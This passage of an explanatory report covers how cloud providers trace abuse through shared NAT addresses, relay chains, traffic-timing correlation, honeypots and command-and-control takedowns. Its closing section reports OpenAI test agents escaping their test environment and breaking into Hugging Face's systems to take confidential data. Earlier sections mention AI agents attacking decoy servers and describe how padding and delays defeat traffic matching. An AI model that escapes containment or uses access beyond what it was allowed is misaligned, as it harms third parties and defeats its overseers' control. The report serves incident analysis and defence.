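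The drawback is that some machines run out of ports while others hardly use theirs. *Port Management to Reduce Logging in Large-Scale NATs* (Tsou, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a debate among network engineers about how to share ports, in which the amount of logging was one consideration. On Google's default settings, a machine can have only 64 connections open to the same service at once, and each port is unavailable for 120 seconds after its connection closes. Over a long period, the machine can therefore open at most about 32 new connections a minute to that service. This limit slows password guessers, but also legitimate programs that make many short connections.

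Small port blocks can also weaken security. Some older DNS servers guard against forged answers by sending each query from an unpredictable port, which a forger would have to guess. These servers need about 64,000 possible ports, but Google's gateway may choose from only 64, so Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits* recommends giving them their own public address.

A dedicated address avoids port sharing. In Azure, a public address assigned to a virtual machine belongs to that machine alone. But IPv4 addresses cost money, and the machine may need a firewall because outsiders can try to connect to it. App Service customers can get dedicated outgoing addresses by paying for a separate environment. A dedicated address for each tenant identifies the account but not the machine, unless the tenant has only one machine. For sandboxes that last a few seconds, the provider would also have to reassign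 the address constantly, so a small error in the reported time could lead to the wrong user.

IPv6 has plenty of addresses, but machines that use it may still share one. Azure's newer NAT gateway can share 16 IPv6 addresses among the machines behind it. A machine that has only an IPv6 address needs translation to reach a server that has only IPv4. If the Paris server has only IPv4, its log will still show a shared IPv4 address. Habib and colleagues, in the study reported by PPC Land, warn against treating IPv6 addresses as permanent identifiers, because cloud providers and CDNs reassign them too.

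A platform could instead attach an identifier to the traffic itself, such as a signed label in each web request. The recipient could include the label in a complaint, and the platform could use it to look up the user without revealing the name to anyone else. In November 2025 Cloudflare proposed a registry format to help websites recognise bots and AI agents cryptographically. This approach works best for programs whose operators want them to be recognised. An attacker can leave out the label unless the platform adds it outside the attacker's control, and the platform can't add one to an encrypted web request without decrypting the request first. Ordinary SSH has no place for such a label, so this approach wouldn't have helped the Paris company.

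### Blocking the whole address

If nobody can find the machine, the target or the provider can block the shared address. With Google's default port blocks, this could affect up to 1,007 uninvolved machines. If they all belong to Birch, the disruption affects only the customer responsible for the attacking machine. If the address belongs to App Service or a container platform, it affects unrelated customers, who may not know why their connections are failing.

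The damage also depends on who blocks the traffic. If the Paris company blocks the address on its own server, Birch loses its backup to Paris but everything else keeps working. If a widely used blocklist includes the address, every machine behind it may lose access to many services. If the provider suspends the gateway, those machines lose the internet connection they get through it.

In 2022 Austrian courts ordered internet providers to block a set of Cloudflare addresses, which cut off access in Austria to thousands of unrelated websites. Those addresses received traffic for websites, but blocking a shared outgoing address has a similar effect on the people behind it. PPC Land reports that Habib and colleagues studied about 196 million addresses that visited sites through Cloudflare on one day in February 2025, after removing detected bots. They found at least two user agents (the descriptions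 that browsers and apps send of themselves) on 44% of the addresses, and more than 7,000 on one address. Counting user agents doesn't give the number of people, since one person may use several browsers and many people may use the same one.

The researchers also tested three possible reasons why some countries share addresses much more than others: the dominance of a single internet provider, mobile network use and a historical shortage of addresses. None of these accounted for the differences, so someone who blocks an address can't easily predict how many other people the block will affect.

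Blocking one address may not stop the attack, because a gateway can have several addresses. On Google Cloud, a machine can use ports on more than one of the gateway's addresses at the same time.

The provider can do less damage by blocking only traffic from the shared address to port 22 on the Paris server. This protects the Paris company before anyone has identified the machine, and it interrupts only one legitimate connection, the backup from 10.0.0.9. The attacker can keep guessing passwords elsewhere, so Birch still has to find 10.0.0.5.

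## Following traffic through relays

The machine that attacked a target may only have been passing on someone else's traffic. An attacker can log in to a machine in one country, have it connect to a target in another, and leave only the middle machine's address in the target's log. Network researchers call the middle machine a stepping stone. To trace the traffic further back, an investigator has to find out who was connected to that machine at the time.

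### Kinds of relay

Many relays are hacked servers. AWS's *Amazon Threat Intelligence identifies Russian cyber threat group targeting Western critical infrastructure* (2025) describes a campaign from 2021 to 2025 that AWS attributes to Russian military intelligence. AWS listed eight addresses the group had used, all belonging to legitimate servers it had hacked. Six of these servers relayed the group's traffic. AWS advised against blocking the addresses automatically, because the owners might still be using the servers.

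Other relays are commercial VPN or proxy services, which send their customers' traffic out from their own addresses, often with many customers behind each one. Moses, Amazon's security chief, reports that someone tried to exploit a software flaw called PHP2Shell against an Amazon decoy on 17 October 2026, four days before the flaw became public. Few people should have known about the flaw then, so the sender's identity would have been valuable, but the address led to a commercial anonymisation network.

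A residential proxy relays traffic through devices in people's homes, so the traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. An attacker can also leave commands on a forum, in a shared document or in a chat service for a program on the attacking machine to collect. The attack traffic itself does not pass through that service.

| Relay | Address the target sees | Who may be able to identify the previous step |
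|---|---|---|
| Hacked server | The server's | Its provider, from flow records, or its owner, from login records |
| VPN or proxy exit | The service's | The service, if it keeps records |
| Residential proxy | A household's | The proxy company, or whoever controls the device |
| Web service used for messages | The address of the machine that collected the orders | The web service, from its account records |

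### From one machine to the one before it

Take the password guesses from Birch's machine vm-42 again, in the version of the example where it had 203.0.113.25 to itself. Suppose its flow records show that it sent the Paris server 1.2 MB between 14:07:31 and 14:19:02 and received 1.6 MB. The provider now lists the connections into vm-42 around that time:

| Connection from | Port on vm-42 | First seen (UTC) | Last seen (UTC) | Into vm-42 | Out of vm-42 |
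|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192.0.2.14 | 22 | 14:03:10 | 14:04:55 | 0.04 MB | 0.09 MB |
| 192.0.2.61 | 22 | 14:07:29 | 14:19:04 | 1.3 MB | 1.7 MB |
| 192.0.2.130 | 443 | 14:11:20 | 14:11:21 | Under 0.01 MB | 0.2 MB |

The connection from 192.0.2.61 fits because it began two seconds before the first guess and ended two seconds after the last, and the amounts of data nearly match in both directions. An SSH connection can carry many others inside it, so this one can account for all 412 guesses. The earlier connection from 192.0.2.14 is also worth checking, since whoever made it may have set up the relay.

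The provider should also check the connections that vm-42 opened. Malware often connects to its controller and receives commands over that connection, because firewalls usually block incoming ones. If the attacker uploaded a password-guessing program an hour earlier and logged off, no incoming connection will match the attack. The provider would then have to consider everyone who had connected since the machine started.

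The next step is to ask the customer for the machine's login records, which would show the username and key that 192.0.2.61 used. AWS (2025) notes that it never sees inside its customers' workloads, so it can't read these records itself. A hacked customer may be glad to supply them, but a VPN company may not have kept any, and an attacker will take the request as a warning.

The first provider can then report 192.0.2.61 to the provider that runs that address, this time with vm-42 as the target, and the second provider can repeat the search. But the second provider may be unwilling or legally unable to name its customer to the first, so the police often have to take over. If the first provider suspends vm-42 immediately, it stops the attack but also cuts the connection it wants to study.

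AWS examined connections in this way in the Russian case and found that addresses the group controlled had kept long-lasting connections to several hacked instances where customers ran network equipment software. It notified those customers. AWS attributed the campaign to Russian military intelligence because the servers and targets overlapped with those of Sandworm, a known group. It doesn't report following the connections back through the hacked servers to the people using them.

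### What encryption leaves visible

A relay normally decrypts incoming data and re-encrypts it with a different key, so an outsider can't match the two sides by their content. But the relay has to send data out soon after receiving it, usually within a fraction of a second. *Non-blind watermarking of network flows* (2012) explains that this leaves packet sizes, counts and timings to compare. These also change slightly in transit because of padding, lost packets that must be resent, and uneven delays.

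In *Tracing the Chain*, Mathews, Wright and Hopper (2026) trained a neural network, ESPRESSO, to make this comparison. They simulated at least 10,000 chains of relays for each of five tunnelling methods, including SSH, covert tunnels through DNS queries, and a mixture in which the method could change at every hop. In one test, the model matched traffic entering and leaving a single machine, which is the cloud provider's task with vm-42. In a harder test, it matched traffic leaving a machine with traffic that had entered the network elsewhere.

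| Tunnelling method | Related pairs found at one machine | Related pairs found across a network |
|---|---|---|
| SSH | 91.8% | 71.0% |
| Mixed | 79.0% | 17.4% |
| DNS | 6.4% | 0.4% |

These figures apply when the model may wrongly match at most one in 100,000 unrelated pairs. A system that watches a whole network needs a limit that strict. Mathews and colleagues imagine a network gateway that sees a million pairs of connections an hour, of which ten belong together. If the model wrongly matched 1% of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms an hour, compared with about ten at a rate of one in 100,000.

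A provider with a good abuse report can tolerate a higher error rate because it already knows the machine and the time. If vm-42 had 40 incoming connections during the attack and one was the attacker's, a 1% error rate would produce about 0.4 wrong matches on average.

The model would probably do worse on a real network. All the unrelated pairs came from the same simulator, so the model never had to distinguish relayed attacks from backups, video or ordinary administration. It also needs packet recordings, because flow records don't include the timing of each packet. A provider could record packets while the relay is still running, but afterwards it may have only start times, end times and totals, as in the invented table for vm-42.

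The provider can also watermark the traffic, which means delaying some packets by chosen amounts and looking for the resulting timing pattern further along the chain. The network at the other end has to cooperate, and attackers have ways to detect and remove the pattern.

### When the match fails

Mathews and colleagues tried to defeat their own model by altering SSH traffic. The results are for matches across a network, again with at most one false match in 100,000:

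| Change to the traffic | Related pairs found |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0% |
| Dummy packets added, doubling the total | 49.6% |
| Dummy packets, and a quarter of packets delayed by up to 1 second | 16.8% |
| Dummy packets, and half of packets delayed by up to 0.5 seconds | 5.4% |
| Dummy packets, and three quarters of packets delayed by up to 1 second | 0.4% |

Delays of up to a second would irritate someone typing commands, but they barely hinder an automated password guesser. An attacker can therefore hide from this kind of matching with little downside.

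False matches also become more numerous when many customers use a relay at once. If 500 customers are using a VPN exit when the attack leaves it, a false-match rate of 1% would give the investigator about five innocent customers, along with the right one if it matched at all. Comparing the times of several separate attacks can shorten the list, because few customers will have been connected for all of them.

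Timing is least useful when the attacker leaves messages on a web service. The attacker might post a command at 09:00 that vm-42 collects at 14:07. The flow records then show only that vm-42 contacted a popular website, as thousands of other machines do every day. The closest case in the experiments is the DNS tunnel, in which a machine repeatedly checks for new data. Even with one false match allowed in every 1,000 pairs, ESPRESSO found only 13.2% of the related DNS pairs across a network. A DNS tunnel still delivers its data fairly promptly, so a message that waits for hours should be harder to match.

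The investigator then has to ask the web service which account posted the message and from what address. If the attacker posted it through a VPN, that address belongs to another relay.

### The cost of a chain

Suppose investigators can get from each relay to the one before it with probability 0.8, and that success at one hop doesn't affect the others. Their chance of getting through three hops is

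0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. With five hops it falls to 33%. To have an 80% chance over three hops, they would need to succeed about 93% of the time at each.

The delays also add up, because the second provider can't start until the first has found the next address. If each hop takes two days, three hops take six, and the third provider needs records that go back at least four days before it received the request. Attacks can be much faster. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, reports AWS's account of an AI agent whose attempt to break into a decoy server took 12.7 minutes, with almost no human help.

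Missed links tend to occur in the same chains. Mathews and colleagues measured how often ESPRESSO could match every link in a chain. For mixed tunnels, with one false match allowed per 1,000 pairs, it found an average of 84.2% of the links in each chain and reconstructed 75.8% of chains completely. If it had missed links independently, it would have completely reconstructed only about 60% of three-link chains. In the incomplete chains, it found on average only about a third of the links.

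Investigations are probably similar. If an attacker rents every relay from companies that ignore complaints, every hop is difficult to trace, so the chance of tracing the attacker could be far below 51%. Three relays at clouds with good records could be easier to trace than the calculation suggests, unless one of them is a VPN exit.

Knowing in advance how many hops remain would help. Mathews and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the number of machines on either side, and it was right 92% of the time for SSH and 79% for mixed tunnels. A long chain is also suspicious in itself, because administrators often connect through one intermediate machine but rarely have a reason to use five.

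### Searching from a known C2 server

A provider can avoid following a chain hop by hop if somebody has already confirmed the address of a C2 server. The provider can search its flow records for every instance that contacted that address, then use its assignment records to find the accounts. One confirmed server can lead to hundreds of hijacked instances that nobody has complained about.

The results need sorting. Suppose a search for an invented C2 server at 192.0.2.44 returns these instances:

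| Instance | Contact with 192.0.2.44 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| vm-203 | A short connection every 60 seconds for nine days | Malware asking for orders |
| vm-310 | One packet to each of 1,000 ports | A scanner, perhaps a researcher's |
| vm-415 | Two long SSH sessions | Someone administering the server, or a relay they used |

The last of these could be the most valuable, since it may lead towards the operator. A search limited to the malware's port would miss it.

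The search has to be limited to the period when the criminals controlled the address, or it will include customers who contacted its previous tenant. It works badly if the C2 server is behind a CDN or on a popular web service, because most of the instances that contact such an address are innocent. Attackers also change their addresses and domains frequently, and a provider can search only its own network.

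In 2023, AWS gave the example of a botnet it had found launching 15 to 20 DDoS attacks an hour. It identified the C2 servers by the extremely high number of requests they received from infected machines. It blocked the servers' addresses across its own network so that hijacked instances there couldn't take part in the attacks. It also contacted the servers' hosting company and the domain's registrar, which took the servers and domain out of use within three days.

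Blocking doesn't require the provider to identify the infected instances, and AWS doesn't describe searching old flow records for them in this case. It does say it uses network traffic logs, along with decoys and malware samples, against botnets and abusive proxies. It also says it takes no action when the evidence is ambiguous, because a mistake could disrupt a customer's business.

### Amazon's decoy servers

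Amazon looks for C2 servers using MadPot, a large network of honeypots, which are decoy machines that look vulnerable and record what attackers do to them. When an attacker installs malware on a decoy, MadPot runs a copy in an isolated environment and analyses its behaviour, including the connections it tries to make. Those connections can reveal the C2 server even if the attacker reached the decoy through a relay.

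The published figures all come from Amazon. In 2023 AWS reported more than 100 million potential threats a day, and it could classify about 500,000 of them as malicious. Scanners typically found a new decoy within 90 seconds, and somebody tried to break in about three minutes later. Computer Weekly quotes Moses as saying there were about 750 million hits a day, but AWS doesn't define "hit" in a way that allows a comparison.

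AWS also says it reported nearly 2,000 C2 servers to hosting companies and registrars in the first half of 2023. In the same post, it says it helped dismantle the sources of 230,000 DDoS attacks on websites. It gives that figure once for the first quarter and once, apparently, for the first half of the year, so at least one of those dates is probably wrong. Amazon says it can generate takedown requests automatically, so the number of requests may be a poor measure of how many a person checked.

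Even if a group changes relays every day, investigators can trace it by searching for distinctive data that it keeps sending. AWS noticed an unusual signature in data that MadPot had captured from Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that spied on critical infrastructure. AWS searched years of stored decoy traffic for that signature and found examples going back to August 2021, as well as other addresses that the group had used more recently.

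Decoys can also capture information about the software behind an attack. According to Moses, MadPot received requests between 3 October and 5 November 2026 from AI agents running on ARTEX, an open-source program that tests security by attacking systems. The requests included the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns. A relay can replace an agent's address but generally passes on whatever the agent sends, so a decoy's record of the requests could contain clues that flow records don't.

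### Where tracing stopped with Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru and Kimwolf, two of the four botnets that American authorities acted against in March 2026, show how far investigators can follow activity through hijacked home devices. CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* reports that the four botnets launched more than 300,000 DDoS attacks. The Daily Perspective's *US Shuts Down Four Botnets Responsible for Record-Breaking Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-written article, adds that the operators of Aisuru and Kimwolf sold devices' addresses as residential proxies.

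A home device can't normally accept connections from the internet because it sits behind the household's router, so the proxy software connects out to a control server and waits for requests. A buyer sends a request to the proxy service, the service passes it to the device, and the device contacts the target. The target can trace the device's address to an internet provider, which can identify the household. But the household probably has no record of the device's connections, and the buyer never connected to the device directly.

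Investigators instead seized the control servers that the devices shared, which let them disrupt the network without finding the owner of every camera and router. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that investigators from the US Defense Department's inspector general carried out the seizures under warrants. Hundreds of thousands of the devices were in the United States, according to *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* (Tsvetkova, 2026).

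Public accounts of the tracing stop at those servers. Paganini (2026), in *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators*, says the operation, which included Canada and Germany, also targeted the people running the botnets, but the US government didn't name them when it announced the seizures. To find out who ordered a particular attack, investigators would need the operators' sales records, or logs on the seized servers that link a buyer to that target. Even then, the buyer may have used a false name and connected through another relay.

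## How long command-and-control takedowns take

Switching off a C2 server disrupts every machine it controls, so it matters how long the server keeps running after someone reports it. No large cloud provider publishes that figure. For related kinds of abuse, researchers have found average takedown times ranging from about an hour to more than eight days. Much of the spread arises because the studies started timing at different moments and some left out cases that hadn't ended.

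### Which clock is running

In a hypothetical case, a criminal starts a C2 server at 09:00 on Monday. A researcher spots it at 15:00 on Wednesday and reports it to the cloud provider at 17:00. The provider's software acknowledges the report a minute later. The provider writes to its customer at 11:00 on Thursday and, after 24 hours without an answer, switches the server off.

| Clock | Length |
|---|---|
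| Start of abuse to detection | 54 hours |
| Detection to report | 2 hours |
| Report to acknowledgement | 1 minute |
| Report to customer notice | 18 hours |
| Report to shutdown (takedown time) | 42 hours |

The infected machines received commands for 98 hours, even though the provider could truthfully advertise a one-minute response. If the abuse desk had acted instantly, they would still have received commands for 56 hours. The Dutch hosting company's median of 48 hours covers only the time until it notified the client, so it isn't a takedown time either.

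Researchers outside the provider often can't see when anyone reported a server, so they measure takedown time from when its address appears on a public blocklist. They also have trouble telling when a takedown happened, because a server may stop answering after the provider suspends the account or after the operator abandons it. A researcher who only checks whether the server is online will count both as takedowns by the abuse desk.

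### Averages and unfinished cases

Suppose a provider handles ten reports, nine of them in 4 hours and one in 30 days, or 720 hours. The mean is

(9 × 4 + 720) / 10 = 75.6 hours,

although the provider dealt with nine of the ten servers in a fraction of that time. The median, the middle value when you put the times in order, is 4 hours. It describes the typical case much better but would stay the same if the slow server had run for a year. The mean is more useful for estimating total harm, because the ten servers ran for 756 hours between them and a single one accounted for 720.

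Servers that are still online when a study ends have no takedown time yet, and leaving them out makes the abuse desk look faster than it is. A survival curve, which shows the share of servers still online after each length of time, can include them.

For example, a study follows ten reported servers. Four go offline after one day, which leaves 60% online. Two others entered the study late and are still running when it ends, two days after the reports about them. That leaves four servers under observation on the third day. Two of these go offline, so the share still online becomes

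0.6 × (1 − 2/4) = 0.3,

or 30%. The last two are still running after ten days. The curve first falls to half or below on day three, so the estimated median is three days. A researcher who counted only the six finished cases would have reported a median of one day. The method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assumes that the servers that entered late would have behaved like the rest.

### Malware sites in 2018 and 2019

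abuse.ch's published averages show how much unfinished cases can matter. They cover websites that distributed malware, many of them hacked, rather than C2 servers. In October 2018, abuse.ch reported an average of 3 days and 2 hours from complaint to shutdown across 38,924 complaints. Only 104 of more than 600 hosting companies averaged under six hours. The fastest, Clouvider, averaged 19 minutes, but that figure came from one site, and the times were accurate only to within an hour.

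By January 2019 the average takedown time had risen to 8 days and 10 hours, according to abuse.ch (2019). DigitalOcean's average had gone from about three and a half days to six and a half, and three large Chinese networks now averaged more than a month. Abuse desks hadn't necessarily slowed down, though, because some of the increase may have come from old sites that went offline and entered the average. The October average left out sites that were still online, some of which had been up for more than three months, and abuse.ch had been sending complaints only since June.

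The Italian hosting company Critical Case had an average takedown time of 21 hours and 58 minutes in October, with 151 malware addresses still online. Both figures were the same in January. Unless abuse.ch hadn't updated the entry, the company had removed nothing in between, yet its average still looked far better than DigitalOcean's.

### Nineteen reports

Nappa, Rafique and Caballero (2013) followed individual reports more closely in *Driving in the Cloud*. They studied exploit servers, which attack visitors' browsers to install malware. At least 60% of the 488 servers they found were at cloud hosting services.

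From September 2012, researchers reported servers that they had already watched for 24 hours. They sent 19 reports and received seven replies. The servers stayed online for another 4.3 days on average, 3.0 if the provider replied and 5.1 if it didn't. One provider disconnected the server immediately. Another forwarded the report to its customer and closed the ticket, and the server ran for 1.7 more days. A third told the researchers to contact the customer themselves and wait five days. The customer then refused to act until the researchers gave their real names.

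Exploit servers that the team didn't report had a median life of 16 hours, and 60% disappeared within a day. The researchers waited a day before they reported anything, and most short-lived servers had gone by then, so the short median isn't evidence that reporting kept other servers alive. The experiment had no comparison group of equally old servers that nobody reported, so it can't show how much time the reports saved.

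### Phishing pages at large clouds

*Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022) measured how long phishing pages stayed up after they appeared on a blocklist. The figures are from the second quarter of 2021, and there seem to be no newer public figures for individual large clouds.

| Network | Phishing addresses | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (one of its networks) | 392 | 2 days 12 hours | 12 hours |
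| Google | 211 | 3 days 15 hours | 6 hours |
| DigitalOcean | 387 | 3 days 5 hours | 24 hours |
| OVH | 802 | 2 days 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Hetzner | 1,633 | 12 hours | 0 hours |

Google's median takedown time is shorter than Amazon's, but its mean is longer. Microsoft isn't among the 20 networks in the ranking. The medians are round numbers because the researchers checked each page at 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours and then once a week. Amazon's true median could be anywhere between 6 and 24 hours.

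Times also varied within a company. The median was two days for pages on Google's appspot.com, where customers run web applications, and 12 hours for those on Firebase, another Google application service. Neither figure measures how long Google would take to stop a rented virtual machine. C2 cases could well take longer, because an abuse desk can confirm a phishing page by opening it, while a C2 server may respond only to the malware it controls. But M3AAWG advises desks to give C2 cases higher priority.

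### C2 servers in 2026

The best current figures on C2 servers themselves are counts. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) lists the networks with the most newly observed servers between January and June, and separately lists those with the most active servers.

| Network | Newly observed | Active | Active in previous half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 1,017 | 77 | 175 |
| Contabo | 374 | 14 | 85 |
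| Amazon | 335 | 41 | 42 |
| Microsoft | 172 | 25 | 27 |
| Google | Not in the top 20 | 22 | 20 |

Spamhaus links the number of new command-and-control servers to poor vetting and warns that this number doesn't show how quickly an abuse desk works. It treats the number of active servers as a better sign of slow handling, but that is also a count, so it doesn't measure how long takedowns take.

It is tempting to turn the two counts into a time. In a stable system, the average number of servers running equals the number that start each day multiplied by their average life in days. Amazon had 335 new servers in 181 days, or 1.85 a day, so 41 active servers would imply an average life of

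41 / 1.85 = 22 days.

The same calculation gives about 26 days for Microsoft, 14 for DigitalOcean and 7 for Contabo. These estimates are unreliable because Spamhaus doesn't explain when it counted the active servers or how long a server had to run to qualify. The formula also works only when the numbers are steady, and DigitalOcean's active count had just fallen by more than half. Even a correct average lifetime would include the time before anyone sent a report, and a few servers that nobody had reported could account for most of the average.

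The direction of change is a little more informative. Arnold (2026) reports in *Botnet Spotlight*, on Spamhaus's blog, that active C2 servers fell by 43% at Amazon and 41% at Google in the second half of 2025, and sees this as a sign of better abuse handling. In the first half of 2026, Google's count rose by two servers and Amazon's barely changed, although the number of new C2 servers at Amazon fell by 38%.

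AWS, Google and Microsoft could show how long takedowns take by publishing figures they presumably already have. For each type of abuse, they would need to give the number of reports received, the number that led to a shutdown, and the median and 90th-percentile times from report to notice and from report to shutdown. They would also have to include cases still open. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell whether a large cloud provider typically takes two hours or two weeks to act on a well-documented report of a C2 server.

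### Suspending domains

Malware often finds its C2 server through a domain, so investigators can also ask a registrar, a company that sells domain names, to suspend the domain. The server keeps running, but infected machines that know only that domain can no longer find it.

Registrars can take down domains very quickly. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) studied domains that criminals had registered for phishing between August 2023 and January 2024. The researchers reported 768 of these domains to 22 registrars and compared them with domains they hadn't reported. After appearing on a blocklist, the reported domains lasted 70 minutes on average and the others 61. The reports made little difference, perhaps because registrars were already following the blocklists or because other people had reported the same domains.

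The DNS Research Federation's *Abuse Mitigation* reports much worse results. The federation processes about 10,000 reports of phishing, malware and scams a day. At the start of November 2024, registrars and the registries that run domain endings such as .com had acted on fewer than 10% of these reports within 24 hours.

Both results can be right. Nosyk and colleagues kept only domains suspended within a month, because suspension helped them distinguish criminals' domains from hacked ones. The federation keeps checking for a year and counts reports that lead to no action. It also includes hacked websites, whose domains a registrar usually shouldn't suspend, and its figure excludes anything the hosting companies did. The 70-minute figure therefore shows how fast suspension can be when it happens, but not how often it happens.

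### Whether speed drives attackers away

*The Role of Hosting Providers in Fighting Command and Control Infrastructure* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Gañán and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence that criminals prefer hosting companies that are slow to take C2 domains down, so a fast abuse desk may do little to keep them away. The researchers used seven years of data on botnets that attacked banks' customers. They matched 11,544 C2 domains to hosting companies and tried to explain why some companies had more than others. Size alone explained about 71% of the variation. Companies differed in how fast they took C2 domains down, but adding speed to the model explained only another 1%.

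One likely reason is that criminals didn't always choose the company. Where the type of hosting was known, most of the C2 domains were on hacked servers, and intruders use whatever vulnerable servers they find. Nosyk and colleagues similarly found that the time a phishing domain stayed up was barely related to which registrars criminals used, possibly because an hour online can be enough to steal passwords. Price mattered much more, with each dollar of discount associated with 49% more malicious registrations.

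Arnold nevertheless expects pressure on some networks to push C2 servers towards others. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Spamhaus's count of C2 domains fell from 3,883 to 369 at the Russian registrar REGRU and rose from 320 to 3,204 at the Indian registrar PDR. This could be an example of such a shift, but REGRU's fall may only reflect the end of a single malware campaign that had caused nearly all of an earlier surge in Russian .ru domains.

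Fast takedowns have another limit. Suppose a criminal runs one C2 server at a time, each lasts for time T, and setting up the next takes time R. The criminal then has a working server for a share of the time equal to

T / (T + R).

If a takedown takes three days and a replacement takes two hours, the operator has a working server 72/74, or 97%, of the time. To reduce that to half, the provider would have to switch off every server within two hours. An operator with a spare server in another cloud avoids even the two-hour gap. Among the exploit operations that Nappa and colleagues tracked across several servers, the average operation used 6.2 servers, but only about 1.2 were working on any one day, which suggests that the operators kept replacing their servers.

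### Coordinated operations

Police, courts and companies can try to remove all of the command-and-control infrastructure at once, so that the criminals have no backup. They may seize servers and domains, arrest the operators, or redirect infected machines to a sinkhole, a server that investigators control. Preparation can take months or years, though the takedown itself can take a day.

In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied such an operation against DDoS-for-hire services, websites that flood a target with traffic for a few dollars a month. They worked with the police and visited the services every Monday to record their activity, and their data begin in July 2021. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest services, about half of those then operating.

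Twenty-five of the 48 services came back, after a median of 19 hours and a mean of 66. Both figures exclude the 23 that never returned. If all 48 are counted, the median is close to the return time of the slowest of the 25, because barely half came back.

In May 2023 the police seized 13 more domains from 11 services, nine of which they had targeted before. All 11 came back, after a median of 42 hours. The median time from registering a new domain to getting the site running had fallen from eight hours to two, so the operators may have been better prepared, though the numbers are small. The services had lost their domain names but not necessarily their servers. After the first seizures, 19 of the 25 returning services used almost the same name with a different ending.

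Services that came back online drew 80–90% fewer visitors at their new domains than at their old ones. The first wave cut DDoS attacks worldwide by an estimated 20–40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most, and the second wave had little measurable effect. Losing a domain can hurt a botnet more than it hurts one of these services, because customers can look up a service's new address in a chat channel, while an infected camera can use only the addresses its malware contains or can generate.

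### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against botnets, shows how uncertain the results of C2 takedowns can be. Its second round, in May 2025, targeted DanaBot and Latrodectus, two kinds of malware that can install other malware. According to Team Cymru's *Inside DanaBot’s Infrastructure*, the company and another research group, Black Lotus Labs, had been working with the police since the first round a year earlier.

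Both kinds of malware dropped out of the 20 with the most C2 servers in the first half of 2025, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2025). Latrodectus was back in the second half with 370 servers, according to the next update. By the first half of 2026 it had dropped out again.

Arnold cites Latrodectus to support the old saying that takedowns without arrests only make criminals smarter. A third round of takedowns in November 2025 offers a rough test. The police arrested the alleged developer of VenomRAT, which lets criminals control a victim's computer, but nobody connected with Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords. Rhadamanthys then fell from 604 C2 servers to at most 65, the lowest number in the top 20, while VenomRAT fell from 185 to 113. So far the malware without an arrest has declined more. However, Rhadamanthys could still return as Latrodectus did, and other criminals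 may be running copies of VenomRAT.

Half-yearly counts are a blunt way to measure the effect of takedowns. The number of Aisuru C2 servers fell from 1,023 to 594 in the first half of 2026, but the later figure includes more than two months before the seizures in March. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) used records of malware downloads to follow individual operations after takedown attempts, and found that responses varied widely. Some operators moved elsewhere, while others showed what criminologists call defiance, in which punishment provokes more offending.

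### Fast and slow cases

The fastest service Bayer and colleagues measured was ngrok, which gives a program on a user's own computer a public web address. Half of its abusive addresses were gone within about five minutes of appearing on a blocklist, and 99% within an hour. The researchers suspect that ngrok looks for abuse itself or works with reporters it trusts. Takedowns are also easier for ngrok than for most services because it can cut off one address without affecting anyone else's website.

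Resellers and hacked customers can slow a case down. In one case, the provider disconnected the server only after Nappa and colleagues wrote again to point out that its customer had taken no action. Reporters can shorten such delays by checking the server daily and following up.

Bulletproof hosts ignore complaints on purpose. Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge* (2026) lists their other methods, including hiding behind resellers, choosing a convenient jurisdiction and moving customers between addresses. Arnold believes most of the remaining bulletproof hosts keep their machines in Western countries, where police can reach them, as they did with the Dutch-based CrazyRDP in 2025.

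Even a bulletproof host may cooperate when the police are involved. Team Cymru calls Stark Industries a key partner in confirming what DanaBot's servers were doing and taking them down. Spamhaus describes the same company as a bulletproof host run by and for people linked to Russia. It found 931 new C2 servers on the company's network in the first half of 2026, second only to DigitalOcean.

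## Tracing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can run commands and use other software without a person directing each step. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out, but it couldn't tell who was running them. It learned that they were OpenAI's a week later, when OpenAI contacted it about OpenAI's own investigation.

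### From the first action to the identification

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Schneier quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the other dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First recovered action |
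| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face production server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
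| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI made the identification on 20 July, 11 days after the first recovered action and 7 days after the last. It doesn't give the hour, so the exact interval is between 10.9 and 11.9 days from the first action and between 6.4 and 7.4 days from the last.

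Those 11 days include some time before the break-in, since on 9 July the agents were still getting out of OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base elsewhere. They first took confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, nine days before the identification.

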